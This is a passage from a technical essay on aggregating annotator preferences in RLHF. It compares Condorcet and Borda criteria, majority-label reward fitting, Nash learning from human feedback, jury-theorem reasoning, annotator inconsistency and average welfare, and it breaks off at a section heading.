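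Micha (2025) argues in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when annotators disagree because their values differ, the Bradley–Terry model has no shared truth to estimate, so it makes more sense to judge an aggregation method by its properties. This is a good argument for using axioms, but it does not determine which ones to adopt. Micha chooses a requirement that extends Condorcet consistency from winners to whole rankings. Reinforcement and immunity to the no-show paradox come from the same tradition, and a developer who started with those would arrive at Borda's rule or something close to it.

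Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for the criterion at greater length, mostly through examples like the one with three colours. They hold that a model should return the response that a majority prefers, and they cite Condorcet for the view that a Condorcet winner represents the population and is a consensus choice. (Their formal definition of majority consistency requires only half the population, so an even split would require a rule to select two different responses at once.) The appeal to consensus is weak in the 51/49 example, where 49 annotators rank A last. Their stronger argument is a theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which shows that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. The theorem derives the selection of A from more general principles, but one of them is a form of independence, which a defender of Borda would reject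 for the reason Dummett gave.

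## How training can be made to select a Condorcet winner

A developer who wants A in the 51/49 example can keep the reward model but train it on the majority's judgment of each pair instead of the annotators' separate judgments. Alternatively, the developer can train the language model directly on win rates, as a game between two models. Both methods select the Condorcet winner under ideal conditions, but they need more information about narrow majorities than developers usually collect.

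### Fitting the reward to majority labels

Xiao and colleagues propose a small change to the Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair of responses, the developer collects several labels, takes a vote, and enters a single comparison in which the majority's choice wins. Write m(y ≻ z) = 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 otherwise, and assume that no vote is tied. The loss for one prompt becomes

L(r) = − Σ m(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ), summed over all ordered pairs of different responses.

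Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives the same kind of condition as in the Borda proof:

Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ m(y ≻ z), where both sums run over the other responses z.

The right-hand side is the number of contests that y wins, which is its Copeland score. The rest of the proof is the same as for Borda, with this score in place of the average win rate. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by their number of majority wins, which is the Copeland rule.

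The Copeland rule ranks a Condorcet winner first because it wins all its contests, while every other response loses at least one. In the 51/49 example, A has two wins, B one and C none. The rule also respects unanimity. If every annotator prefers B to C, then B beats C and every response that C beats, so B has at least one more win than C.

Accounts differ on how common majority labels already are. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce annotators' judgments to a majority vote before fitting and treat disagreement as noise. Xiao and colleagues think developers usually buy one label per pair, because a second would double the cost.

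### A loss without a minimum

Xiao and colleagues' proof sets the derivative to zero, which assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. The loss has no such minimum in the 51/49 example. Because A has two wins, a zero derivative would require σ( r(A) − r(B) ) + σ( r(A) − r(C) ) = 2, but each term on the left is below 1. The same problem arises with every Condorcet winner, so the proof doesn't cover the case where one exists, which is the only case Condorcet consistency applies to.

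The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. If the rewards tie a pair or rank it against its majority, that pair adds at least log 2 (about 0.69) to the loss. Spreading the rewards further apart in the order A, B, C brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero. Once the loss is below log 2, the rewards must rank all three pairs in the majority's order. If the responses below a Condorcet winner form a cycle, the loss can't approach zero, but the winner still comes first once the loss is within log 2 of its lower limit.

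Siththaranjan and colleagues' penalty on squared rewards also solves the problem, because it keeps the rewards finite without changing their order. With a penalty of (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² and λ = 0.1, the rewards in the 51/49 example are 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. With λ = 0.01, they are about 3.4, 0 and −3.4.

These rewards have two weaknesses. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, although annotators split 51 to 49 on the first pair and were unanimous on the second. The size of the gap also depends on λ, which has nothing to do with the annotators. If the starting model gives each response a probability of one third and τ = 1, exact RLHF would raise A's probability to 83 percent with the first set of rewards and 97 percent with the second, compared with 29 percent with standard labels.

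DPO has no separate reward to penalize, so with majority labels the loss keeps falling until A has all the probability, however large τ is. Shi and colleagues say that Azar and colleagues had already argued that RLHF and DPO are prone to overfitting, and had proposed a method called IPO to avoid it.

### How many labels a majority needs

Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more labels and annotators. How many depends on how close the vote is. Suppose a developer samples annotators at random from a large population in which 51 percent prefer A to B and 49 percent prefer B to A. Three labels would produce a majority for A with a probability of 51.5 percent, compared with 51 percent for a single label. With 101 labels, the probability is about 58 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes nearly 6,800 labels. If the population were split 60 to 40, about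 65 labels would be enough for the same probability.

Majority labels therefore work well when the majority is large, but Borda's rule is also more likely to select the Condorcet winner in that case. If 80 of the 100 annotators had ranked A over B over C and 20 had ranked B over C over A, A would have 160 Borda points to B's 120. In the 51/49 example, where the choice of rule matters, a small sample of labels gives almost no evidence about which response should win.

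### What one label per pair guarantees

Xiao and colleagues base their defence of ordinary RLHF on a theorem that it is Condorcet consistent if every pair of responses has exactly one label. The theorem holds because, with one label per pair, each recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. Ranking responses by average win rate (Borda) therefore gives the same order as ranking them by number of wins (Copeland).

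The theorem concerns the recorded labels, whose Condorcet winner may differ from the population's. Suppose that a different randomly drawn annotator labels each of the three pairs in the 51/49 example. The label comparing B with C always favours B. The labels comparing A with B and A with C each favour A with probability 0.51. The table lists the sets of labels the developer can record.

| Recorded labels | Probability | Response with the highest reward |
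|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 0.26 | A |
| B beats A and C | 0.49 | B |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.25 | None, all three tie |

The fit selects the recorded winner whenever there is one, as the theorem guarantees. But that winner is B almost twice as often as A, even though A is the Condorcet winner in the population. The average number of recorded wins is 1.02 for A, 1.49 for B and 0.49 for C. These averages are the responses' Borda points divided by 100, so random single labels reproduce the Borda scores on average, but with a lot of noise.

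In the cyclic case, B and C receive the same reward even though every annotator prefers B to C. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the one-label fit can violate unanimity in this way. They don't consider this critical, because majority labels remove the problem.

The result changes if the same annotator judges all the responses to a prompt. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, each ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which produces between 6 and 36 comparisons. If one annotator ranks A, B and C, no cycle can occur, and the recorded Condorcet winner is that person's favourite. The developer is in effect letting a randomly chosen annotator decide, so the winner is A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49.

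A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose thousands of prompts each have one response like A, one like B and one like C, with one label per pair. If the network gives corresponding responses the same scores across prompts, it can't fit every prompt's labels separately. A-like responses beat B-like ones in 51 percent of the labels, and the standard fit, which ranks B first, again minimizes the loss. The one-label theorem applies only to a model that can score each prompt's responses independently, and such a model would have learned nothing that carries over to a new prompt.

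Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels, and advise developers who collect several labels per pair to use majority votes. That advice is sound for anyone who accepts the Condorcet criterion. But the theorem cannot show that RLHF succeeds because it agrees with majorities, since one label per pair gives little information about what the majority wants. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats the result in its review of earlier work without distinguishing the majority of the collected labels from the majority of the population, so a reader could easily take it as a claim about the population.

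### When the reward is linear in fixed features

In the results so far, each response's score can be set separately. A simple reward model instead describes each response by a list of numbers, its features φ(y), and learns one weight for each feature, so that r(y) = θ · φ(y). The features might come from the last layer of a pretrained language model, leaving only the weights θ to learn. Luise Ge, Micha and five co-authors showed that such a model can violate pairwise majority consistency, in addition to the failure of unanimity mentioned earlier. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majorities form a strict ranking of all responses, the rule returns that ranking. The violation can occur even when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

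An extreme example shows how unanimity can fail. Suppose the reward depends only on length, and responses A, B and C have 1,100, 100 and 110 words. A positive weight on length ranks them A, C, B, and a negative weight ranks them B, C, A. The weight that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss has the same sign as the sum, over all pairs, of the vote margin times the difference in length. A beats B and C by two votes each, which contributes 2 × 1,000 and 2 × 990. B beats C by 100 votes but is 10 words shorter, which contributes 100 × (−10). The total is +2,980, so the weight is positive and the reward ranks C above B, although all 100 annotators prefer B. The unanimous pair has little influence because its two responses are almost the same length.

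Length is too crude a feature to express the ranking of the 51, but Ge and colleagues' result holds even when each annotator's preferences are linear in the features. Halpern and colleagues state the unanimity result for a wide class of convex losses, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common one would not fix the problem. They add that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer reward models.

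Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when the features can represent the majority ranking. With two suitable features, a model can give three responses any scores, yet the standard fit still puts B first, as before, instead of returning the majority ranking A, B, C. Training on majority labels fixes this, because if some weights θ produce the majority ranking, scaling them up brings the loss toward zero, and any fit with a loss below 0.69 must produce the same ranking.

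Majority labels do not restore unanimity. In the length example, they weight all three contests equally, so the total is 1,000 + 990 − 10 and C still ranks above B. Sometimes no choice of labels can put the Condorcet winner first. For example, if A had 105 words, a reward based on length would always place it between B and C, or tie all three.

Ge and colleagues therefore build the ranking one position at a time. Their method considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that at least one of these rankings puts first, it gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. If annotators' own preferences are linear, such a ranking always exists, because each annotator's own ranking qualifies. The method satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency,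 and it selects any response that a majority ranks first. In the original length example, it would rank B first, C second and A last, because no other available ranking respects the unanimous preference for B over C.

Xiao and colleagues call majority labels a cleaner solution than this procedure. They can avoid it because they let every response have its own score, which removes the difficulty Ge and colleagues set out to solve. Neither result exactly covers a modern reward model, since developers usually train the features together with the weights.

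### Training on win rates as a game

A reward model puts all responses on one scale, and much of the trouble above comes from that step. Maximal lotteries avoid it. Let M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y) be the margin by which annotators prefer y to z. That no other distribution beats a maximal lottery p on average then means that, for every distribution q,

E[ M(y, z) ] ≥ 0, where y comes from p and z from q.

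Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to language models. The developer first trains a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the win rate of one against the other. Two language models π and π′ then play a game. Each generates a response, and π's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that an annotator prefers its response. The game is zero-sum because one model's gain is the other's loss. Training looks for the model with the best worst-case payoff:

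π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P( π ≻ π′ ).

For a single prompt with a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, the solutions of this game are exactly the maximal lotteries. When the list of responses is short, a linear program can find one. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so developers approximate a solution through self-play, training the model against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

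Suppose A is the Condorcet winner. A model that always answers A wins at least half the time against any opponent, because A ties with itself and beats every other response. If a model sometimes gives another response, an opponent that always answers A beats it more than half the time. Always answering A is therefore the only strategy that guarantees winning at least half the time. Shi and colleagues credit this result to Maura-Rivero and colleagues and to Kaizhao Liu and co-authors, who proved it independently.

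If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response, so the equilibrium has to mix several. Without ties, the equilibrium therefore gives all the probability to one response exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner, whether it wins by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

### What a KL penalty does to the game

Developers normally keep a KL penalty during training, and the uniqueness proof doesn't allow for one. Suppose that both players pay a penalty of τ · KL for departing from the starting model π₀. By the same formula that solves the RLHF objective, the equilibrium satisfies

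π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π) / τ ),

where P(y ≻ π) is y's win rate against a response drawn from the trained model itself. When τ is large, π stays close to π₀, and P(y ≻ π) is close to y's average win rate against the starting model's responses. If those are also the responses that annotators judged, this is the Borda score. A heavily penalized game therefore favours the Borda winner.

The table gives the equilibrium for the 51/49 example when the starting model assigns each response one third. (The values of τ aren't comparable with those for RLHF, because payoffs here are probabilities rather than rewards.)

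| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | under 0.01% |

B has the higher payoff as long as the model answers C more than 2 percent of the time, because B always beats C, and this then outweighs its narrow loss to A. A overtakes B only when τ falls below about 0.08. A developer who chose NLHF to keep C from affecting the choice between A and B would not get that benefit at moderate penalties.

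### Which payoffs work, and how much error they tolerate

Shi and colleagues ask whether the payoff has to be the win rate itself. They replace P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for an arbitrary function Ψ, assume that no two responses tie, and prove that the game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t < ½.

In words, a losing response must score strictly less than a tie, and a winning response must score at least as much as a tie. The proof that this condition is sufficient follows the earlier argument. Always answering with the Condorcet winner guarantees at least Ψ(½), and any other strategy scores below Ψ(½) against an opponent that does so. Two responses are enough to show that the condition is also necessary. If losing scored as much as a tie, for example, a model could give the losing answer without lowering its score.

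The condition is weak. Ψ doesn't have to increase, and a win can have the same payoff as a tie. For example, a payoff of −1 for losing and 0 otherwise would still select A. The log-odds, Ψ(t) = log( t / (1 − t) ), would also select A, and using them makes the game equivalent to the standard RLHF objective when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Shi and colleagues present the log-odds game as a natural extension of RLHF to populations that don't fit that model. However, the game needs some adjustment for unanimous pairs, because B's win rate of 100 percent against C would give an infinite payoff.

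The same theorem applies when the preference model is inaccurate, because its estimates can be treated as the true win rates distorted by Ψ. The game still selects the true Condorcet winner if the estimate for every pair is on the correct side of one half and a response compared with itself gets exactly one half. Shi and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of robustness. Their proof needs estimates on the correct side only for pairs that include the Condorcet winner, so an error about which of B and C wins would not change the result.

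That kind of robustness offers little protection when majorities are narrow. In the 51/49 example, if the preference model estimates A's win rate against B at 49.5 percent instead of 51 and gets the other pairs right, B becomes the Condorcet winner in the estimated game and receives all the probability. The same error would not change the Borda order, because B's average win rate against the other two responses is 74.5 percent and A's is 51. With large majorities, the Condorcet winner can be more robust than the Borda order. A response that beats every rival by 70 to 30 remains the Condorcet winner despite errors of almost 20 points, while two responses with nearly equal Borda scores can change places after a small error.

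A preference model's estimates can also depend on the order in which it reads the two responses. Suppose a model adds three percentage points to the win rate of whichever response comes first. It would then estimate that A beats B 54 percent of the time when A comes first, and that B beats A 52 percent of the time when B comes first. Each seems to beat the other, which violates the condition. Averaging A's win rate over the two orders gives the correct figure of 51 percent. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee that the two estimates add up to 100 percent, although they are mainly concerned with cases that have no Condorcet winner.

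A preference model has one advantage over majority voting on each pair: it can learn from single labels. From thousands of similar prompts with one label per pair, it can estimate that A-like responses beat B-like ones 51 percent of the time, which a vote on any one prompt could not show. A developer could use these estimates to create majority labels and then fit an ordinary reward model to them, but for a split this close the estimates would have to be accurate to within a percentage point.

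### Comparing the methods in practice

The case for these methods is so far mostly theoretical. Xiao and colleagues support majority labels with proofs and leave further exploration to future work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some links between social choice and methods such as NLHF and maximal lotteries are at the preprint stage and not yet settled practice.

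An experiment would also need a measure of success that doesn't favor one of the two criteria by design. Suppose standard RLHF has produced a model that answers B, and NLHF one that answers A. The NLHF model would win a head-to-head test, but only by the 51 to 49 margin noted earlier, which takes thousands of judgments to detect. If the researchers instead compared each model with a baseline that answers C, the RLHF model would win 100 percent of its comparisons and the NLHF model 51 percent. The head-to-head test favors the Condorcet winner, while the baseline test favors the response with the better record against C, even though the annotators and the two models are the same in both.

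## When annotators share one standard

Annotators may disagree because some of them are wrong. If a prompt asks for the year of a treaty and three responses give different years, at most one is correct, and annotators who prefer another have made a mistake. But if the prompt asks for a poem for a colleague's retirement, 51 annotators can prefer a funny one and 49 a solemn one without anyone being mistaken.

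A developer should judge Condorcet consistency differently in these two cases. For the treaty, annotators share a standard and their votes are evidence about a fact, so a good rule finds the correct response as often as possible. What the majority wants matters little if it has the date wrong, and the developer can set the votes aside and look the date up. For the poem, the votes can't reveal a fact because there isn't one, so the developer has to defend the rule as a fair or useful way to settle a conflict. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard alignment methods assume annotators always share a standard.

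### When both criteria select the same response

If one Bradley–Terry model fits the whole population, the choice between Condorcet and Borda makes no difference, because the response with the highest reward beats every other response more than half the time and also has the highest average win rate. The training method matters less too. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with RLHF and with NLHF and finds that they have the same properties under this assumption.

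A weaker condition is enough. Win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if, for any three responses y₁, y₂ and y₃,

if P(y₁ ≻ y₂) ≥ ½ and P(y₂ ≻ y₃) ≥ ½, then P(y₁ ≻ y₃) ≥ max( P(y₁ ≻ y₂), P(y₂ ≻ y₃) ).

Under this condition, if the first response beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must beat the third by at least the larger of those two margins. The Bradley–Terry model meets the condition because the reward gap between the first and third responses is the sum of the other two gaps.

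*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) proves that under this condition a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. Let w be the Condorcet winner, y any other response and z a third. Then w does at least as well against z as y does. If y beats or ties z, this follows from applying the condition to w, y and z in that order. If y loses to z, its win rate against z is below one half, while w's is above. The theorem assumes that every opponent is equally likely, but the proof compares w and y one opponent at a time, so the result holds for any candidate distribution D.

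The 51/49 example violates the condition by a wide margin. A beats B 51 percent of the time and B beats C 100 percent of the time, so the condition requires A to beat C 100 percent of the time, but A does so only 51 percent of the time.

The two criteria can disagree even when there is no Condorcet cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can reproduce the direction of every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The 51/49 example has no cycle, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 put A, B and C in the majority's order. Borda's rule still selects B because it also depends on the size of each majority.

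Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that the two rules agree, but they can also agree without it. If the two blocs split 80 to 20 instead of 51 to 49, the win rates still violate the condition, yet A wins under both rules. Meeting the condition also doesn't prove that annotators share a standard. If 60 annotators rank A over B over C and 40 rank them in reverse, every majority is 60 to 40 and the condition holds. Both rules select A, although the two groups may have opposed values.

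### Condorcet's jury argument

Condorcet treated votes as evidence. His jury theorem concerns two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, and p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 101 annotators, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if p = 0.6, but only about 2 percent of the time if p = 0.4. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust the majority on questions where most people hold a misconception.

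How strongly a vote supports an option depends on the size of that option's lead. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, a two-vote lead for A makes the odds that A is better (p / (1 − p))². For p = 0.6, the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69 percent. For p = 0.8, they are 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. These figures don't account for C.

Condorcet argued that when there are more than two options, one that beats each of the others by majority is the most likely to be best. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) says this is not strictly true, because Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option. But according to Young, Condorcet did find a correct method for identifying the most probable ranking. That method is Kemeny's rule, which Risse defends as the Condorcet Proposal.

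### The most probable ranking and the most probable best response

The 51/49 example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the three responses have a true ranking, and all six possible rankings are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that annotators judge each pair independently, and each judgment is correct with probability p, which is above one half. If a ranking contradicts d of the 300 judgments, the probability of the data given that ranking is p³⁰⁰⁻ᵈ · (1 − p)ᵈ, which is proportional to φᵈ, where φ = (1 − p) / p is below 1. The table shows each ranking's probability relative to the probability of the ranking A, B, C.

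| True ranking | Judgments it contradicts | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 98 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 100 | φ² |
| B, C, A | 102 | φ⁴ |
| A, C, B | 198 | φ¹⁰⁰ |
| C, A, B | 200 | φ¹⁰² |
| C, B, A | 202 | φ¹⁰⁴ |

A, B, C is the most probable ranking for every p above one half, and Kemeny's rule selects it. But the probability that B is the best response is the sum over both rankings that put B first. B is therefore more probably best than A when

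φ² + φ⁴ > 1 + φ¹⁰⁰.

The term φ¹⁰⁰ is negligible unless p is very close to one half. Without it, the two sides are equal when φ² ≈ 0.618, or p ≈ 0.56. B is more likely to be best when p is below that value, and A when p is above it. At p = 0.51, the probability of being best is 63 percent for B and 36 percent for A. A's probability rises to 61 percent at p = 0.6 and 94 percent at p = 0.8.

The unanimous votes make it almost certain that B is above C. That leaves three possible places for A: above both, between them, or below both. B comes first in two of these three cases, so before anyone compares A with the others, the odds are two to one that B is better than A. A's two-vote leads over B and C are evidence that A comes first, but when annotators are barely better than chance, leads this small are too weak to overcome those odds, and B is still more likely to be the best.

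This also undermines the argument for ignoring C when choosing between A and B. If the annotators are estimating a true ranking, their judgments about B and C change the probability that A is better than B, so leaving those judgments out discards evidence.

Borda's advantage depends heavily on having little data. With 1,000 annotators split 510 to 490 in the same way, the threshold falls from about 0.56 to about 0.506. If the model is correct, then with enough annotators the true best response wins each head-to-head vote with a proportion close to p, and both rules select it. When annotators share one standard, the choice of rule is therefore a question of how to estimate the best response from limited data.

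Elkind and Shah report in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that Young's analysis of the most probable winner rests on an example and appears to be flawed. His calculation seems to allow the true order to contain cycles, which he did not intend. With three responses, this doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, because a cyclic order has no best response and the remaining orders are the six in the table, but it can affect the comparison with four or more. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah later proved the corrected result. For a fixed number of voters, the most probable best option is always a Borda winner when p is close enough to one half, and it always comes first in some Kemeny ranking when p is close enough to 1. A Condorcet winner comes first in every Kemeny ranking, so Condorcet consistency is the right policy for sufficiently reliable annotators.

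A developer who doesn't know p could compute every option that is most probable at some value of p, as Elkind and Shah propose. In the 51/49 example, this gives A and B. Elkind and Shah tested the method on simulated votes generated from a true ranking with random errors, using five or seven voters and five or seven options. The method returned a single option more than 80 percent of the time, and in those cases the level of error did not affect the answer. They left out three-option votes because, they said, the Borda and Kemeny winners are always the same there, but the 51/49 example is a counterexample.

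### Whether error could produce the 51/49 split

The calculation above assumes that annotators share a standard, but the votes make that hard to believe. At p = 0.56, the probability that all 100 annotators would correctly place B above C is about one in 10²⁵. Even at p = 0.67, the value that best fits all 300 judgments, the probability is below one in 10¹⁷.

A defender of the shared standard could say that some comparisons are harder than others. B and C might be identical except for an obvious mistake in C, while A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with either. Win rates of 51, 51 and 100 percent would then be unsurprising.

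The individual rankings still don't fit this explanation. If errors on the two hard comparisons were independent, about a third of the annotators who submit a ranking would place A between B and C. In the example, every annotator ranks A either above both or below both.

Two opposed blocs are therefore evidence that the annotators aren't making independent errors about one standard. The blocs may have different values, or they may disagree about a fact, if 49 annotators share a misconception that A contradicts. In that case a correct answer exists, but neither the jury theorem nor Young's analysis helps find it, because both assume independent errors. Adding annotators from the same population would only measure more precisely how common the misconception is, so the developer would need an expert or a reliable source.

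Ordinary training data doesn't record who gave each label, so the labels look the same whether annotators form two blocs or make independent errors on hard comparisons. To tell the difference, a developer has to record annotator identities and give each annotator more than one pair per prompt.

### How much annotator disagreement is error

Asking annotators to repeat a judgment is the most direct test for random error. Suppose an annotator has a stable preference and labels it correctly 80 percent of the time. Two of their labels for the same pair will then agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so will labels from two different annotators with the same preference and error rate. If annotators agree with each other less often than with themselves, the gap is a sign of stable differences between them. In the 51/49 example with 20 percent label errors, each annotator would repeat their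 choice between A and B 68 percent of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators would agree only 50 percent of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a retest. The study's 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. Under the simple model above, the overall figure corresponds to an error rate of 20 percent. With so few judgments, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent, even if the judgments were independent.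 Differences between people can't explain the reversals, because each participant was compared only with themselves.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar reversals in two existing datasets of scores out of 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, the scores that the same annotator gave to nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, about 20 percent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 240 of 673, about 36 percent. The second figure overstates the inconsistency because it includes pairs in which, by the paper's own analysis, one prompt deserved a higher score. When prompts differed only in wording, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of pairs and by more than 30 in 17 percent.

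Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference. For instance, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases, they judged that the annotator had formed an opinion on the spot and weighed the considerations differently each time, as with a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. Only one case seemed to involve a real but unsettled view. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, these proportions don't show how much of the disagreement between annotators is error.

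Scores may also exaggerate the problem for training based on comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that expert annotators judging aesthetics agreed more when they compared pairs than when they scored items separately. The correlation between individual annotators' rankings and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores.

Annotators who consistently disagree with each other don't necessarily have different values either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so they are answering different questions. A retest cannot detect this. The remedy is clearer instructions, after which the annotators might agree.

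Ambiguous material is another source of disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined 14 studies in which people and language models sorted texts into categories. The models disagreed with a human coder mostly on texts where the human coders also disagreed with each other, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were unclear. The studies involved classification rather than preferences, and the evidence doesn't distinguish texts with no right answer from texts whose right answer is hard to find.

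*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses before choosing. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which the study interprets as indecision, disagreed with others more often, while those who reread the text agreed more often. If different priorities were the main cause of disagreement, annotators who gave the same reason for their choice, such as accuracy or conciseness, should have agreed much more often. The association between shared reasons and agreement was only borderline significant (p = 0.055), which does not rule out a real effect.

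Together, these studies show that random error and unclear tasks are common, but none measures how much of the remaining disagreement comes from values. Measuring this would require several annotators to judge the same pairs more than once, under instructions they all understand the same way.

Errors matter even when annotators have different values. If both blocs in the 51/49 example mislabel 20 percent of their comparisons, A's win rate against B falls from 51 to 50.6 percent, and the Condorcet and Borda winners stay the same. But error rates may differ between groups. PluriHarms (Ghafouri et al.) found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this link between consistency and ratings may be an artefact, since someone who rates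 almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering could then remove a point of view along with the noise. Even a small difference in error rates can reverse a narrow majority. If the 51 mislabel 20 percent of their comparisons and the 49 only 18 percent, B beats A by 50.4 to 49.6 percent in the recorded labels and becomes the Condorcet winner, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

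## Strength of preference and average welfare

Utilitarians object to Condorcet consistency because a head-to-head vote counts a weak preference as much as a strong one, so 51 people who hardly care can override 49 who care a great deal. Borda's rule would avoid this objection if Dummett was right that the rule roughly measures strength of preference.

### Two populations with the same rankings

Suppose that all annotators in a bloc have the same utilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Both populations in the table would submit the same rankings as in the 51/49 example.

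| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, the 51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First population, the 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average welfare** | 0.51 | 0.949 | 0.245 |
| Second population, the 51 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second population, the 49 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **Average welfare** | 0.951 | 0.541 | 0.466 |

In the first population, average welfare is 0.44 higher if the model answers B instead of A, because the 51 lose only 0.1 each while the 49 gain 1 each. In the second population, average welfare is 0.41 higher with A, because the 51 would lose 0.9 each if the model answered B and the 49 would gain only 0.1 each.

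A rule that uses only rankings must select the same response for both populations, so it will be wrong for one of them. A Condorcet-consistent rule selects A, which is the right choice for the second population, while Borda's rule selects B, which is right for the first. Borda's rule counts C's place between B and A in the rankings of the 49 as evidence that they strongly prefer B. That evidence is accurate in the first population, where the 49 like C much better than A, but misleading in the second, where they like A and B almost equally.

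With a majority this narrow, which response gives higher average welfare depends almost entirely on which bloc cares more. Response A does if the average gain among the 51 is more than 49/51 (about 96 percent) of the average loss among the 49.

### What inconsistent labels reveal

So far, we have assumed that every annotator labels every pair according to a fixed ranking. Real annotators sometimes change their labels, and in the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* they did so more often when they had seen little difference between the responses. How consistently an annotator labels a pair therefore gives some information about how strong their preference is.

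A common way to model this is to give each annotator i their own Bradley–Terry model:

Pᵢ(y ≻ y′) = σ( β · ( uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′) ) ).

The sharpness β determines how closely labels follow utilities. At β = 5, an annotator picks the better response about 62 percent of the time when its utility is higher by 0.1, and more than 99 percent of the time when it is higher by 1.

In the first population, this means that the 51 choose A over B 62 percent of the time and the 49 almost never do, so A's win rate against B is about 0.32. In the second population, the 51 choose A 99 percent of the time and the 49 choose it 38 percent of the time, so its win rate is about 0.69. B is now the Condorcet winner in the first population and A in the second. In each case, the Condorcet winner also has the highest average welfare, and Borda's rule selects it too.

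Weak preferences produce labels that nearly cancel out, whereas strong ones produce labels that mostly point the same way. When β is small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, and the win rate becomes

P(y ≻ y′) ≈ ½ + (β/4) · ( W(y) − W(y′) ),

where W is average welfare. As long as this approximation is good, head-to-head majorities and Borda scores both put responses in order of average welfare, and the dispute between the two criteria disappears.

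As β grows, labels become more consistent and contain less information about strength. The table shows which response each criterion selects.

| β | First population (B is better): Condorcet | First population: Borda | Second population (A is better): Condorcet | Second population: Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | B | A | A |
| 25 | B | B | A | B |
| 50 | A | B | A | B |

Borda's rule starts to fail in the second population when β passes about 19. The Condorcet winner becomes the wrong choice in the first population when β passes about 39. At that value, the 51 pick A over B 98 percent of the time even though they barely care which they get.

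Cleaning the data can therefore lead a developer to select a worse response. Suppose a developer asks each annotator the same question many times and keeps only the more frequent answer. In the first population at β = 5, this would remove nearly all the random error and restore the 51 to 49 vote for A, even though the raw labels would have selected the much better response.

### Why win rates cannot identify average welfare

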